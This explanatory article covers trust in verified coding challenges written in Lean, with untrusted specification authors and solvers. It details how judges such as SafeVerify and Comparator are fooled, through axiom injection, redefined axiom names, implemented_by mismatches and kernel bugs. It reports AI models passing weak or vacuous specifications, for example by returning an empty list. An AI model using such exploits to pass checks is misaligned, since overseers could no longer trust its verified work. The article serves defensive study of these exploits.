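# Who Writes the Specification When Verified Coding Challenges Come from Untrusted Contributors

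## What a verified coding challenge is and what its proof guarantees

A verified coding challenge is a programming problem with a formal specification, which defines in a logical language the outputs a program may give for each input. A solver submits a program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a computer checks the proof. A checked proof covers every input, whereas an ordinary programming contest runs each entry on a finite set of test inputs.

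Researchers use such challenges to measure how well AI systems write correct code, and since November 2024 at least one website has let anyone post them. A stranger may have written the specification there, and a proof guarantees only that the code meets that specification, even if the specification is wrong.

### Lean, its kernel and its axioms

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a machine can check. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are all proof assistants. The examples below use Lean, which is also a programming language, so a function and the theorem about it can be in the same file.

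Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, called a proof term, just as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". Checking a proof means checking that the proof term has the right type. A small program called the kernel does this, and according to Lean's reference manual it "does nothing other than check proof terms". People seldom write proof terms by hand and instead use programs called tactics to construct them. Because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, a bug in a tactic cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. Lean's logic is simple enough for other people to write their own checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, scores these checkers on valid proofs and on invalid ones they should reject.

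An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones: `propext` (two statements that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (a rule for treating related objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (which picks an element from any non-empty type). Users can declare more, which is risky because Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. Lean's manual gives an example that declares a falsehood as an axiom and then uses it to prove 2 = 5. Lean's *Axioms* chapter explains that, as a safeguard, Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so anyone can print the list. Even `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, appears there as an axiom. A judge, meaning the software that accepts or rejects solutions, can therefore accept only proofs whose axioms are all on a fixed list.

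### A sorting challenge that the empty list passes

Suppose an author wants a function that sorts a list of natural numbers into ascending order, and posts this:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

theorem mySort_spec (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (mySort xs) := sorry
```

The solver must replace both `sorry`s, supplying a definition for the one after `def`, called a definition hole, and a proof for the one after `theorem`. `List.Pairwise` compares each element with every later one, as LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.List.Pairwise* page explains, so the theorem states that no element of the output is larger than any element after it, which is a good way to express "the output is in ascending order".

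A solver may now submit this:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_spec (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (mySort xs) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two elements out of order, which is `List.Pairwise.nil` in Lean. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the solver has exploited no bug and added no axiom. The theorem is true, but the author meant to state a different one.

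The missing clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

```lean
theorem mySort_spec (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (mySort xs) ∧
    List.Perm (mySort xs) xs := sorry
```

`List.Perm` holds when two lists contain the same elements the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 2], the empty-list function would now need a proof that [] is a rearrangement of three numbers, and no such proof exists. Real sorting functions satisfy both clauses. *Week 9*, a set of course notes on specifications in Lean, proves them for insertion sort, and Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas* proves them for merge sort. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a correct sorting function by the same two clauses in Rocq.

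The repaired version permits exactly one output for each input. This follows from a theorem on the Lean community's *List Permutations* page, which states that two lists are equal if they are rearrangements of each other and are both sorted by the same antisymmetric order (one in which a ≤ b and b ≤ a force a = b).

A clause that is nearly right is harder to spot than one that is missing. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial chapter for another verification language, begins with a deliberately weak sorting specification. It requires the output to have the same members as the input, but not the same number of each, so a function may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Prose explanations can also be wrong. *Week 9* claims that a function returning the empty list would satisfy the rearrangement clause on its own. That is true only when the input is empty, though a function that returns its input unchanged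 would always satisfy the clause. The Lean definition below that claim in the notes is correct, but no proof checker will flag the mismatch, because the kernel does not process the English.

The empty-list trick has also appeared outside the classroom. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. One specification was for a function meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. It required the result to be in order and, for every x, that x be in the result if and only if x is in the input *and* occurs exactly once in the result. If the result is empty, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x, so the condition holds. A model returned [] with a valid proof. Any ascending selection of distinct elements from the input would also have passed. The requirement that each element occur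 exactly once should have been a separate clause. The file included a test case with a six-element expected answer, but only in a comment, which the kernel ignores.

### Faithful, weak, over-strict and vacuous specifications

Let R(x, y) mean that the author's description allows output y for input x, and let D be the set of inputs that the description covers, that is, those x with at least one permissible y. The written specification has a precondition P(x), its assumption about the input, and a postcondition Q(x, y), its requirement on the output. For a function f, a checked proof establishes:

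> for every x, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x)).

The author wanted something else:

> for every x in D, R(x, f(x)).

A specification is **faithful** when P(x) holds for exactly the inputs in D and, for each of those inputs, Q(x, y) holds for exactly the outputs y with R(x, y). The two displayed statements then accept the same programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether AI agents can turn problem descriptions into specifications, likewise defines faithfulness as equality between the formal and the intended relation.

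A **weak** specification accepts some program that the description rules out. This can happen because Q is too generous: for some covered input it allows an output that R forbids. The ascending-only challenge does this at x = [3, 1, 2], y = []. It can also happen because P is too narrow. If P(x) is false for an input in D, the proof establishes nothing about that input and the program may do as it likes there. Add to the repaired sorting challenge the assumption that the input has no repeated elements, and a function passes if it sorts such lists and returns [] for all the others. (In both situations some program must still be able to meet the rest of the specification; otherwise nothing passes, right or wrong.)

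An **over-strict** specification rejects some program that the description allows, or rejects all programs. Q may be too demanding. For example, changing ≤ to < in the repaired sorting challenge makes it impossible, because no rearrangement of the input [2, 2] is strictly ascending. P may also be too broad, so that Q constrains the output on inputs the description doesn't cover. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with binary search, where the task is to return the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted array, or −1 if k is absent. One of their faulty specifications checks the array's length but omits the assumption that the array is sorted. A correct binary search can fail on unsorted arrays, so its author cannot prove the theorem, although a slower scan from left to right would pass.

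A postcondition that admits too much lets wrong programs pass, while a precondition that admits too much causes correct programs to be rejected. Agarwal and colleagues call both "unsound" because they compare pairs of inputs and outputs, which suits testing a specification on examples. To work out who is harmed, one has to know which half is at fault. Another of their faulty specifications has a precondition that the array is *strictly* increasing. Every number then occurs at most once, so the word "leftmost" adds no requirement, and a program that returns any match can pass. A specification can also be both too weak and too strict. For example, a sorting specification that requires the output to be strictly ascending, but not to be a rearrangement of the input, accepts [] for every input and rejects the correct answer for [2, 2].

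A **vacuous** specification is the extreme case in which P(x) is false for every x. For example, adding the assumption `(h : xs.length < 0)` to the sorting theorem makes it vacuous. No list has negative length, so any function satisfies the theorem, and the proof is one line that derives the conclusion from the impossible assumption.

A postcondition that is always true has much the same effect, although it need not be a mistake. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) contains a theorem with the postcondition `True` about a program that reorders one array to follow the order of another. The theorem establishes that the program returns a result without failing, given bounds on the two input lengths, but not that the result is correct. The paper labels it a totality theorem. Whether it is faithful depends on the description it is meant to match, so it is faithful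 to "this program never fails on inputs of this size" but would be close to worthless for "this program reorders the array".

This is also why no proof assistant can establish by itself that P and Q match R. To state that claim in Lean, someone must first write R in Lean, and the Lean version might not match R either.

### Code with Proofs: the Arena

Code with Proofs: the Arena is the website that opened this kind of challenge to everyone. Its pseudonymous developer announced it on the Lean community's chat server on 14 November 2024. *Code with Proofs* (GasStationManager, 2024) describes a site where users create coding problems whose specifications are Lean theorem statements, other users submit code and proofs, and the Lean proof checker judges the submissions. The software is open source. The developer started the demo site with some relatively easy problems from their own benchmark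 and invited users to add more.

The stated goal was to collect and share data for training open-source coding AI. Nine days earlier, *A proposal for Safe and Hallucinatio-free coding AI* (GasStationManager, 2024) had named the lack of data as a major obstacle to AI that proves its own code correct. It proposed two remedies, crowdsourcing and autoformalization (machine translation of ordinary-language problems into formal statements). One reader, Shreyas Srinivas, objected that the companies training models would gain far more than the people writing the data. GasStationManager replied that contributors could choose a licence that forbids commercial use, and that a separate system of bounties might emerge. The larger aim has stayed the same. *GSAI Seminar August 2025* (GasStationManager, 2025) argued that people can be sure of AI-written code if they require a machine-checkable proof with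 it.

Early work focused on catching invalid solutions. Within a day of the launch, Lean experts had gotten bogus solutions through the first checker, and the developer began building a stricter one, SafeVerify. The challenges themselves received less attention. One user noticed that the site accepted challenges that did not compile, and the announcement describes no review of whether a theorem statement matches its problem.

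A program can meet a faithful specification and still run slowly or behave incorrectly once compiled. The repaired sorting challenge has no clause about running time, so it accepts slow insertion sort as well as fast merge sort. In March 2025 GasStationManager posted a challenge that tries to include such a clause, asking for Fibonacci numbers with a specification that counts how often the program performs an operation. Eric Wieser, one of the Lean experts in the launch thread, pointed out that Lean gives no strong guarantee that the compiled code behaves like the definition in the proof. He posted a function that printed 0 when run, despite a valid proof that its value is at least two.

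### Four cases of trust

Lean's guide to validating proofs separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It also distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as malicious for this purpose, so someone who submits a model's output without reading it is an untrusted solver, even if they mean well.

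In ordinary proof checking, the kernel checks the file and a person reviews the list of axioms. This is enough when both the author and the solver are trusted, and it catches unfinished proofs, stray axioms and accidental bugs in tactics. For proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards, the guide recommends a stricter tool called comparator. Somebody first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the solver's file in a sandbox, replays the proof through the kernel and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, uses this method. Its authors write the statements, outsiders submit solutions, and the score depends only on comparator's result.

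| Author | Solver | What checking the proof settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | trusted | Ordinary checking is enough | A team verifying its own code |
| trusted | untrusted | A hardened judge is enough | *Lean Eval* |
| untrusted | trusted | The proof is valid; what it proves may not match the description | A research group running its own prover on public challenges |
| untrusted | untrusted | Same gap, and the solver also needs a hardened judge | The Arena |

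Hardening cannot protect against an untrusted author. The guide's list of what comparator does not rule out includes "human error or misleading presentation of the theorem statement". Trusting an author also has to mean more than believing they are honest, because an honest author could have posted the ascending-only challenge by mistake. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. On the Arena, the author and solver may also be the same person, who posts a challenge with a known gap and then collects the credit for solving it.

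Who is hurt most depends on the specification's fault. Over-strict specifications mostly hurt solvers, who can spend days on a theorem that has no proof because they cannot easily tell whether it is impossible or just hard. Weak specifications also hurt solvers, though less, because someone who wrote a real sorting function gets the same mark as someone whose function always returns [].

A sponsor who pays for solutions loses money if the specification is too weak. This risk matters to projects related to the Arena. In *Progress Report #1*, GasStationManager describes a collaboration on proof checking with TheoremMarketplace, a blockchain contract for theorem bounties. If the checker's verdict releases the payment, the sponsor of the ascending-only challenge could pay for a program that always returns an empty list.

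Whoever runs the code bears the most direct risk, and may never have seen the specification being written. GasStationManager's *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* presents an app in which a user writes a specification or takes one from the Arena, and an AI agent supplies code with a proof. If the solution passes, the program is guaranteed to satisfy the specification, but a user who picked the challenge for its title may think the guarantee covers more than what is in the specification.

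The Arena exists for people who train models. If a trainer pairs the description "sort this list" with a verified solution that returns [], the resulting example is wrong but certified as correct. Someone who runs one program may notice that the output is empty, but a trainer collecting thousands of challenges will read few of them.

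## How a judge checks an untrusted solution against a trusted challenge

### The Arena's first judge

By the morning after the Arena's launch, two Lean experts, Kevin Buzzard and Eric Wieser, were competing to get false solutions past its judge, and both succeeded. Buzzard wrote that the point was to show "how people can be evil in various ways". He recalled that an earlier site had paid bitcoin for proofs in Coq, and that people found hacks and took all its bitcoin.

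According to GasStationManager, the judge first compiled the solver's function separately, so that nobody could hide the theorem inside a comment. It then looked for the warning that Lean prints when a proof contains `sorry`, and passed the solution if there was no warning. This check was weak because the judge inserted the solver's text into the challenge's file, and one line of a Lean file can change what the following lines mean.

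Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean compiles the file. Every tactic is one, and users can write their own. A metaprogram can define new syntax, read and write files, and edit the environment, which is Lean's table of all the definitions, theorems and axioms so far. Wieser advised that the judge stop relying on text and warnings, and instead compile the submission, load the result and look in the environment for the theorem and its statement.

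### Common tricks and the checks that stop them

The simplest trick is to declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then cite that axiom as the proof. Lean prints no warning because the file contains no `sorry`. The added axiom does appear in the list of axioms the theorem depends on, and Wieser suggested accepting a theorem only if that list contains no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

Wojciech Nawrocki soon got around that check too. The list identifies axioms by name, so Nawrocki wrote a metaprogram that edited the environment to make the name `propext` stand for a falsehood. Anything follows from a falsehood, so Fermat's Last Theorem had a two-line proof, and the list of axioms showed only the innocent-looking `propext`. Kim Morrison recommended replay, in which a separate program sends each declaration from the compiled file through the kernel again, in an environment that the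 solver's metaprograms have not touched. There `propext` has its proper meaning and the proof fails. Replay also catches theorems that a metaprogram added without proof, and bad proofs from a file that had switched off kernel checking.

A solver can also leave the theorem's text alone and change what it means. In the sorting challenge, for example, the solver might supply a new ordering on the natural numbers under which every number is ≤ every other. The line `List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (mySort xs)` would look the same but be true whatever `mySort` returned. To stop this, the judge compiles the challenge separately and compares its compiled statement with the solution's, since Lean replaces all notation in compiled statements with the definitions behind it.

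A solver can even submit no theorem at all, by crashing Lean when it has reported no error but has not yet stored the theorem. A judge that looks for the theorem in the compiled file will find it missing.

None of these checks helps if code in the submission has already rewritten the challenge file or the judge. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that a malicious library can compromise the machine that builds it, making any later check meaningless. The judge therefore has to compile submissions in a sandbox, which limits the files and programs the code can reach.

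### SafeVerify

GasStationManager put most of these checks into SafeVerify, which became the Arena's judge on 24 November 2024, ten days after the launch. SafeVerify takes a compiled target file, in which some proofs and definitions are still `sorry`, and a compiled submission that should fill them in. According to its documentation, it first replays both files. It then checks that each declaration in the target has a match in the submission with the same name, kind (such as definition or theorem) and type. Definitions must also have the same body, unless the target's version depends on a `sorry`. Finally, it checks that the submission uses only the three standard axioms and contains no definition marked `unsafe`. An optional setting also rejects functions marked `partial`, which may run forever. People writing pure proofs have good reasons to use partial functions in their tactics, but a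 platform for verified programs should turn the setting on.

Challenge authors can easily miss that the exception for unfinished definitions can let a solver change the specification itself. Suppose the author of the sorting challenge puts the whole specification into a definition called `SortsCorrectly`, which mentions `mySort`. Because `mySort` is unfinished, `SortsCorrectly` also depends on a `sorry`, so SafeVerify lets the solver replace the body of `SortsCorrectly` with `True`. The documentation suggests having such a definition take the function as an argument, which removes the dependence.

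*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presents a false proof, which SafeVerify accepted. A metaprogram had put a negative machine number where the kernel expects a natural number. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers then found that this malformed number was neither at most a certain bound nor above it. Hanson used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem, again with only `propext` in the list of axioms.

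The trick relied on an `unsafe` definition. SafeVerify was supposed to reject such definitions, but it checked for them after replay, which skips them. GasStationManager moved the check earlier within six hours. Henrik Böving, who develops Comparator, the stricter judge that Lean's guide recommends, thought the problem was not limited to natural numbers. A compiled Lean file consists largely of pointers into memory, and a program that loads the file follows them without checking them. Böving expected that a skilled attacker could craft other malformed files, and concluded that a secure judge should never load the solver's compiled file directly.

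### Comparator, step by step

In *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) asked Böving how Comparator would work. Böving was still writing it at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and replied that the basic idea is to trust the challenge file and assume that the solution is "arbitrarily evil".

The operator supplies the two files and a short configuration that names the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. As the documentation of *Comparator* described the process in July 2026, the tool then does the following:

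1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox. Code there can read the whole file system, but can write only to the project's build directory and to the system's device files.
2. It runs a separate program, also in a sandbox, that exports the compiled challenge as plain text.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports. Every definition that the theorem's statement uses must be the same in both.
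5. It checks that the proofs use only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution's declarations through the kernel.

Exporting to text defeats Hanson's trick. The malformed number prints as the ordinary number 4294967296, so the proof no longer checks when Comparator reads the text back in.

In step 4, Comparator checks every definition that the theorem statement depends on, directly or indirectly. For the repaired sorting theorem, these include `List.Pairwise`, `List.Perm`, the ordering on natural numbers, and the definitions they use in turn. A solver who has tampered with any of them fails. The comparison is literal, so an equivalent theorem stated in a different form doesn't match.

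If every step succeeds, Comparator guarantees that each named theorem in the solution has the same statement as in the challenge, uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones, and has a proof that the kernel accepts.

This guarantee rests on six assumptions. The operator must control or trust the project's build configuration and everything the challenge imports, directly or indirectly. The operator must not have compiled the solution or any other hostile file beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge. The machine must have the sandbox and export programs, the sandbox must have no hole that the solution exploits, and the kernel must be correct. Comparator must run without administrator rights.

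The second assumption discouraged some people. In December 2025, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) found few users. Boris Alexeev, who had been using AI to solve problems posed by Paul Erdős, replied that he checked proofs by hand or with his own easily exploitable script. He usually compiles parts of a solution for a long time before it is finished, which seemed to violate that assumption. Rute and Chris Henson pointed out that solvers can compile as much as they like if the final check happens on a clean copy.

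Comparator is fast enough for a final verdict but slow for training AI models, where a checker has to score large batches of proofs while expensive hardware sits idle. A check that Böving timed took 20 seconds on one processor core, because Comparator rechecks all the parts of Lean's mathematical library that the proof needs. Rute warned that developers would use faster and weaker checkers instead, and that models would learn to exploit them.

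### How lean-eval handles submissions

The *Lean Eval* benchmark runs Comparator as a public service. Each problem consists of three files, according to the security document in its repository, lean-eval. `Challenge.lean` contains the trusted statement, `Submission.lean` contains the solver's proof, and `Solution.lean` is a generated bridge that restates the theorem and cites the solver's proof. The solver controls only the submission and any helper files beside it. For each evaluation, the service takes all other files from a clean copy.

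According to the security document, the only step of an evaluation that runs the solver's code is the sandboxed build of the solution. The document also considers whether a submission could cheat during that step by starting a background process that outlives the build and swaps the compiled file before Comparator exports it. The maintainers tried this attack in May 2026, and it failed at its first step because code inside the sandbox could start no program except Lean. They noted that someone would have to repeat the test if a future version of Comparator permitted more programs. Other tests run automatically, including one that plants fake passwords in the surrounding system and confirms that the submission can't read them.

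Since September 2026, solvers have submitted solutions through a web service. They give a problem's identifier, and the service looks up the current statement in a protected catalogue, so solvers never supply the statement. The service archives each submission before evaluating it and allows each person up to four active submissions.

The judge has also become stricter. In May the security document listed the judge's reliance on a single kernel as a weakness. According to the documentation of *Lean Eval*, by December 2026 every solution had to pass both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. By then, Comparator and its export program also came with Lean, and bubblewrap had replaced the earlier sandbox program.

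### Bugs in the kernel

A second kernel became more valuable in July 2026, when a bug in Lean's kernel became public. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it and listed no axioms (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). The kernel had failed to check some arguments to type parameters that a data type never uses, so a metaprogram could register an ill-formed type and derive a falsehood from it. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to the kernel on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

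The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that the bug was exploitable even through Comparator. Exporting to text does not protect against a flaw in how the kernel reads a correctly exported declaration. A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this one worked only if the attacker's code ran in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator's users were safe from it.

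Nanoda also accepted Kumar's proof. According to the release notes, this was because the proof also exploited a separate, unrelated bug in nanoda, which its maintainers had only just fixed. Brossard took nanoda's acceptance as evidence that an independent recheck was not enough. A second kernel does help, because an attacker needs a flaw in each, but a single proof can exploit both.

The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list several further soundness fixes and identify one more bug that had affected Comparator's users. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) described three new ways to prove a falsehood, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda would have stopped the first two, because it caught the exploits of the first and does not use Lean's own runtime, which the second depended on.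 But nanoda had the third bug too and accepted the false proof. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter far more to a platform that takes proofs from strangers than to a team checking its own work.

In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena was testing 36 builds of different checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, as did 13 other builds. This is good evidence that known errors have not returned, though it cannot rule out new ones. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, who expects more: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." An open platform should update its kernels quickly and keep every accepted solution so it can recheck them after each fix.

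### Proved code and compiled code

Comparator's guarantee applies to theorems. People who take programs from the Arena also want to run them, but they run a compiled version of the definition in the theorem, which can behave differently from the definition itself.

The Arena discussion came to this problem when GasStationManager raised a concern about cheating on challenges that ask for something hard to compute, such as a Nash equilibrium of a game (a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). The axiom `Classical.choice` lets a solver take "some equilibrium" from the set of all equilibria without saying how to find one. Lean normally can't compile such a definition, so GasStationManager proposed running each submitted function on one test input.

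Wieser replied with the function that prints 0 despite a proof that its value is at least 2. The code defines a number as "some number that is at least 2". Such a number exists, since 3 is one, and the theorem that the number is at least 2 follows directly from the definition. The definition also has an `implemented_by` attribute, which makes the compiler use another function that returns 0. The attribute doesn't affect the kernel's check, so the proof is still valid. The program runs, and testing it exposes the problem only if somebody compares the output with the specification.

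`implemented_by` has legitimate uses, mainly to replace a slow definition with a fast equivalent. GasStationManager planned to ban it by searching submissions for the word, but Morrison warned that a solver could easily evade this. Mario Carneiro argued that Lean should track these replacements as it tracks axioms. That is hard to do after the fact, because the compiler doesn't record which replacements it has made. Morrison thought that replay removes them, so a platform might compile programs from the replayed version instead of the solver's file. Wieser pointed out that some definitions in Lean's core library would still disagree with their compiled versions.

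In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published an example of that in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It involves the function that extracts part of a string. When the function is called for one byte at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, since nothing is there, but the compiled code returned the entire string.

To turn this into a false theorem, the firm used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proof. Ordinary evaluation proved that the piece was empty, `native_decide` proved that it was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction. But each use of `native_decide` adds an axiom, because the kernel does not check the compiled code's answer. The axiom list for this proof contained the three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name,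 so any judge that allows only the standard three would have rejected it. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers fully fixed it within five days of the report.

Checking a proof's axioms helps establish that the theorem is proved, but the compiled program can still behave differently from what the theorem states. On an affected version of Lean, a solver could write a function that takes a piece of a string at a huge position and prove, using only standard axioms, that the result is always empty. The proof is valid because it concerns the function's logical definition, but the compiled function returns the whole string. A judge who searched the submission for `implemented_by` or `native_decide` would find neither.

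Running time is another gap in the checks. Wieser described a way around the operation count in GasStationManager's Fibonacci challenge. The function could first check whether the operation it has received is the one that does the counting. If it is, the function returns the right answer without calling the operation; otherwise, it does the slow computation. No ordinary program can make that comparison, but a definition that uses `Classical.choice` can. GasStationManager intended to ban such definitions anyway, but Wieser suspected that a solver could evade the ban with `implemented_by`.

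### Definition holes and the author trap

In mathematical benchmarks the solver usually supplies only a proof, but in a coding challenge the solver also supplies the program, which is a definition hole. Comparator can't require the body of `mySort` to match the challenge, where it is just `sorry`. When Joseph Myers asked about such challenges in October 2025, Böving replied that the tool would reject any solution because a definition in the theorem's statement had changed. Comparator now lets the operator list the holes by name. For each hole, it checks that the name and type match, that the definition uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Everything not on the list must still match the challenge exactly, so `SortsCorrectly` would be safe here even if it mentioned `mySort`.

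Comparator's documentation warns that solvers can game many challenges that contain holes. In its example, the solver must define a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge author wants the answer `True` or `False`, but a solver can define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial.

Bolton Bailey had raised the same problem in the Arena's first week. GasStationManager suggested letting the solver choose between proving a statement and proving its negation, which works because it removes the hole. A coding challenge has to keep the hole, because the solver's task is to write the program that fills it.

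The lean-eval security document calls this the "author trap". If the theorem doesn't fully specify the definition, a solver can fill the hole with something trivial and pass. The ascending-only sorting challenge has this flaw because it accepts the empty list. According to the document, Comparator cannot detect the problem, and any automatic test would be "at most a heuristic". lean-eval guards against it by having people review every problem with a hole before adding it to the benchmark.

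Comparator's documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a human, on every *solution* to a challenge with holes. On the Arena, that would mean checking every solution to every coding challenge. The reviewer would also need to know what the author meant, and a reviewer who knows that might as well correct the specification once, before anyone starts work.

### When the author is untrusted too

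Comparator's first assumption fails on a platform where anyone may post a challenge. The tool's answer is still correct, but it shows only that the solution proves whatever the challenge's author wrote. Step 4 compares the solution with a reference that nobody has checked. An author can define a trick ordering on the natural numbers in the challenge itself. The solution then uses the same ordering, so the two files match and the solution passes.

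The challenge file can also contain metaprograms, and on the Arena its author can choose which libraries to import. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which its documentation describes as additional paranoia because the challenge is supposed to be trusted. On an open platform, that sandbox is essential. Comparator's second assumption, that the operator has not compiled hostile files beforehand, also fails there. The tool's own first step compiles a challenge that may be hostile, with permission to write to the directory where it will build the solution. It would be safer to build the two in separate copies of the project. The platform could also restrict challenges to a fixed set of imports and forbid metaprograms in them, which would barely limit most people who write coding problems.

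Such measures protect the machine and make it harder to disguise a specification, but they don't help when the specification is plainly written and wrong. Böving warned Rute against generating challenge files automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI model's output, calling it "an easy trap for correctness". Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes anyway.

Expert readers may not notice a flaw in time either. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes 48 hours or more to expose. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the specification.

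Rute proposed a remedy for theorems that are easy to state. Someone writes the statement again without seeing the original, then uses the submitted solution to prove the new version. If the proof succeeds, the original was at least as strong as the new statement. Comparator then has a trustworthy reference again, but only if the platform can find a second author whom it trusts more than the first.

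## How honest authors get specifications wrong

Honest authors who know Lean well still write specifications that do not match their descriptions. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, because experts wrote the statements and other researchers later checked them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of mathematical problems in Lean, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a collection of 161 coding problems with hand-written Lean specifications.

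For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, leaving out three that did not fit Lean. They spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it. They described the specifications as complete and free of loopholes.

### Missing clauses

The simplest error is to leave out part of what the description asks for, as in the sorting challenge that accepts the empty list. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality holds. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show that common Lean versions of it in miniF2F, a set of 488 olympiad-level problems, contain only the inequality, so a proof that ignores the equality cases is accepted as a full solution. Coding problem 79 in CLEVER asks for a number in binary,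 but its specification doesn't require the digits to be 0 or 1.

A gap is harder to see when the specification looks thorough. Problem 72 in CLEVER is to decide whether a list is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards) whose sum is at most w. The obvious specification is that the result is true if and only if both conditions hold. Thakur and colleagues rejected that version because a model could copy the condition into its program and get an almost trivial proof. The paper presents their replacement as an example of how to avoid such shortcuts. It requires that the list be a palindrome if the result is true, and that the result be false if the list is not a palindrome. These two clauses are logically equivalent, and another such pair covers the sum. Nothing requires the result ever to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies the specification.

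Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate their testing tool on the same mistake in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*. Their example function should report whether an array is a rotated sorted array. The draft specification uses "implies" where it needs "if and only if", so a function that always returns false again satisfies it.

### Missing and contradictory assumptions

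CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, includes one about 997 points in a plane. The task is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the theorem is false and nobody can prove it.

Leaving out an assumption makes a theorem stronger and can make it false. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes the theorem easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call both "specification errors" and write that such errors typically make a problem easier, but that is true only when part of the conclusion is missing.

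Some missing assumptions do no harm. One exercise in ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems, concerns a linear map from a finite-dimensional space V, and the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The Lean theorem is more general than the exercise but still true, because the proof only needs a subspace that complements the map's null space, and the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees that one exists in any dimension. The audit nevertheless treats the assumption as essential.

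Contradictory assumptions make a theorem vacuous. One CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. An early Lean version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period. In Lean, 0 counts as a period of every word, since shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumption therefore contradicts itself, and a model used the contradiction to "prove" the theorem without any combinatorics. Considering only periods greater than 0 fixes the error.

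An honest author can get a specification wrong by leaving out one word. A problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems, assumes that for every positive n, the terms a_d of a sequence, taken over all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version omits "positive" and assumes this for every natural number, including 0. Lean defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies 0 = 1, which makes the theorem vacuous.

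Specifications can also conflict, so that a program could meet any one of them but not all of them. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software projects, lets AI agents submit a proof of such a conflict, because these errors can survive both compilation and a curator's review.

### "And" for "implies", and missing parentheses

Suppose a requirement R should apply only when a condition C holds. The author should write C → R, which requires nothing when C is false. If the author writes C ∧ R instead, the specification requires C to be true, even on inputs where C is false.

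CLEVER's problem 49 is an easy exercise that asks for 2ⁿ modulo p, which makes sense when p is positive. The reference specification, which the benchmark uses for scoring, wrongly joins "p is positive" to the rest with the symbol for "and", so no output can satisfy it when p = 0. A solution needs a proof for every p, so no program can pass.

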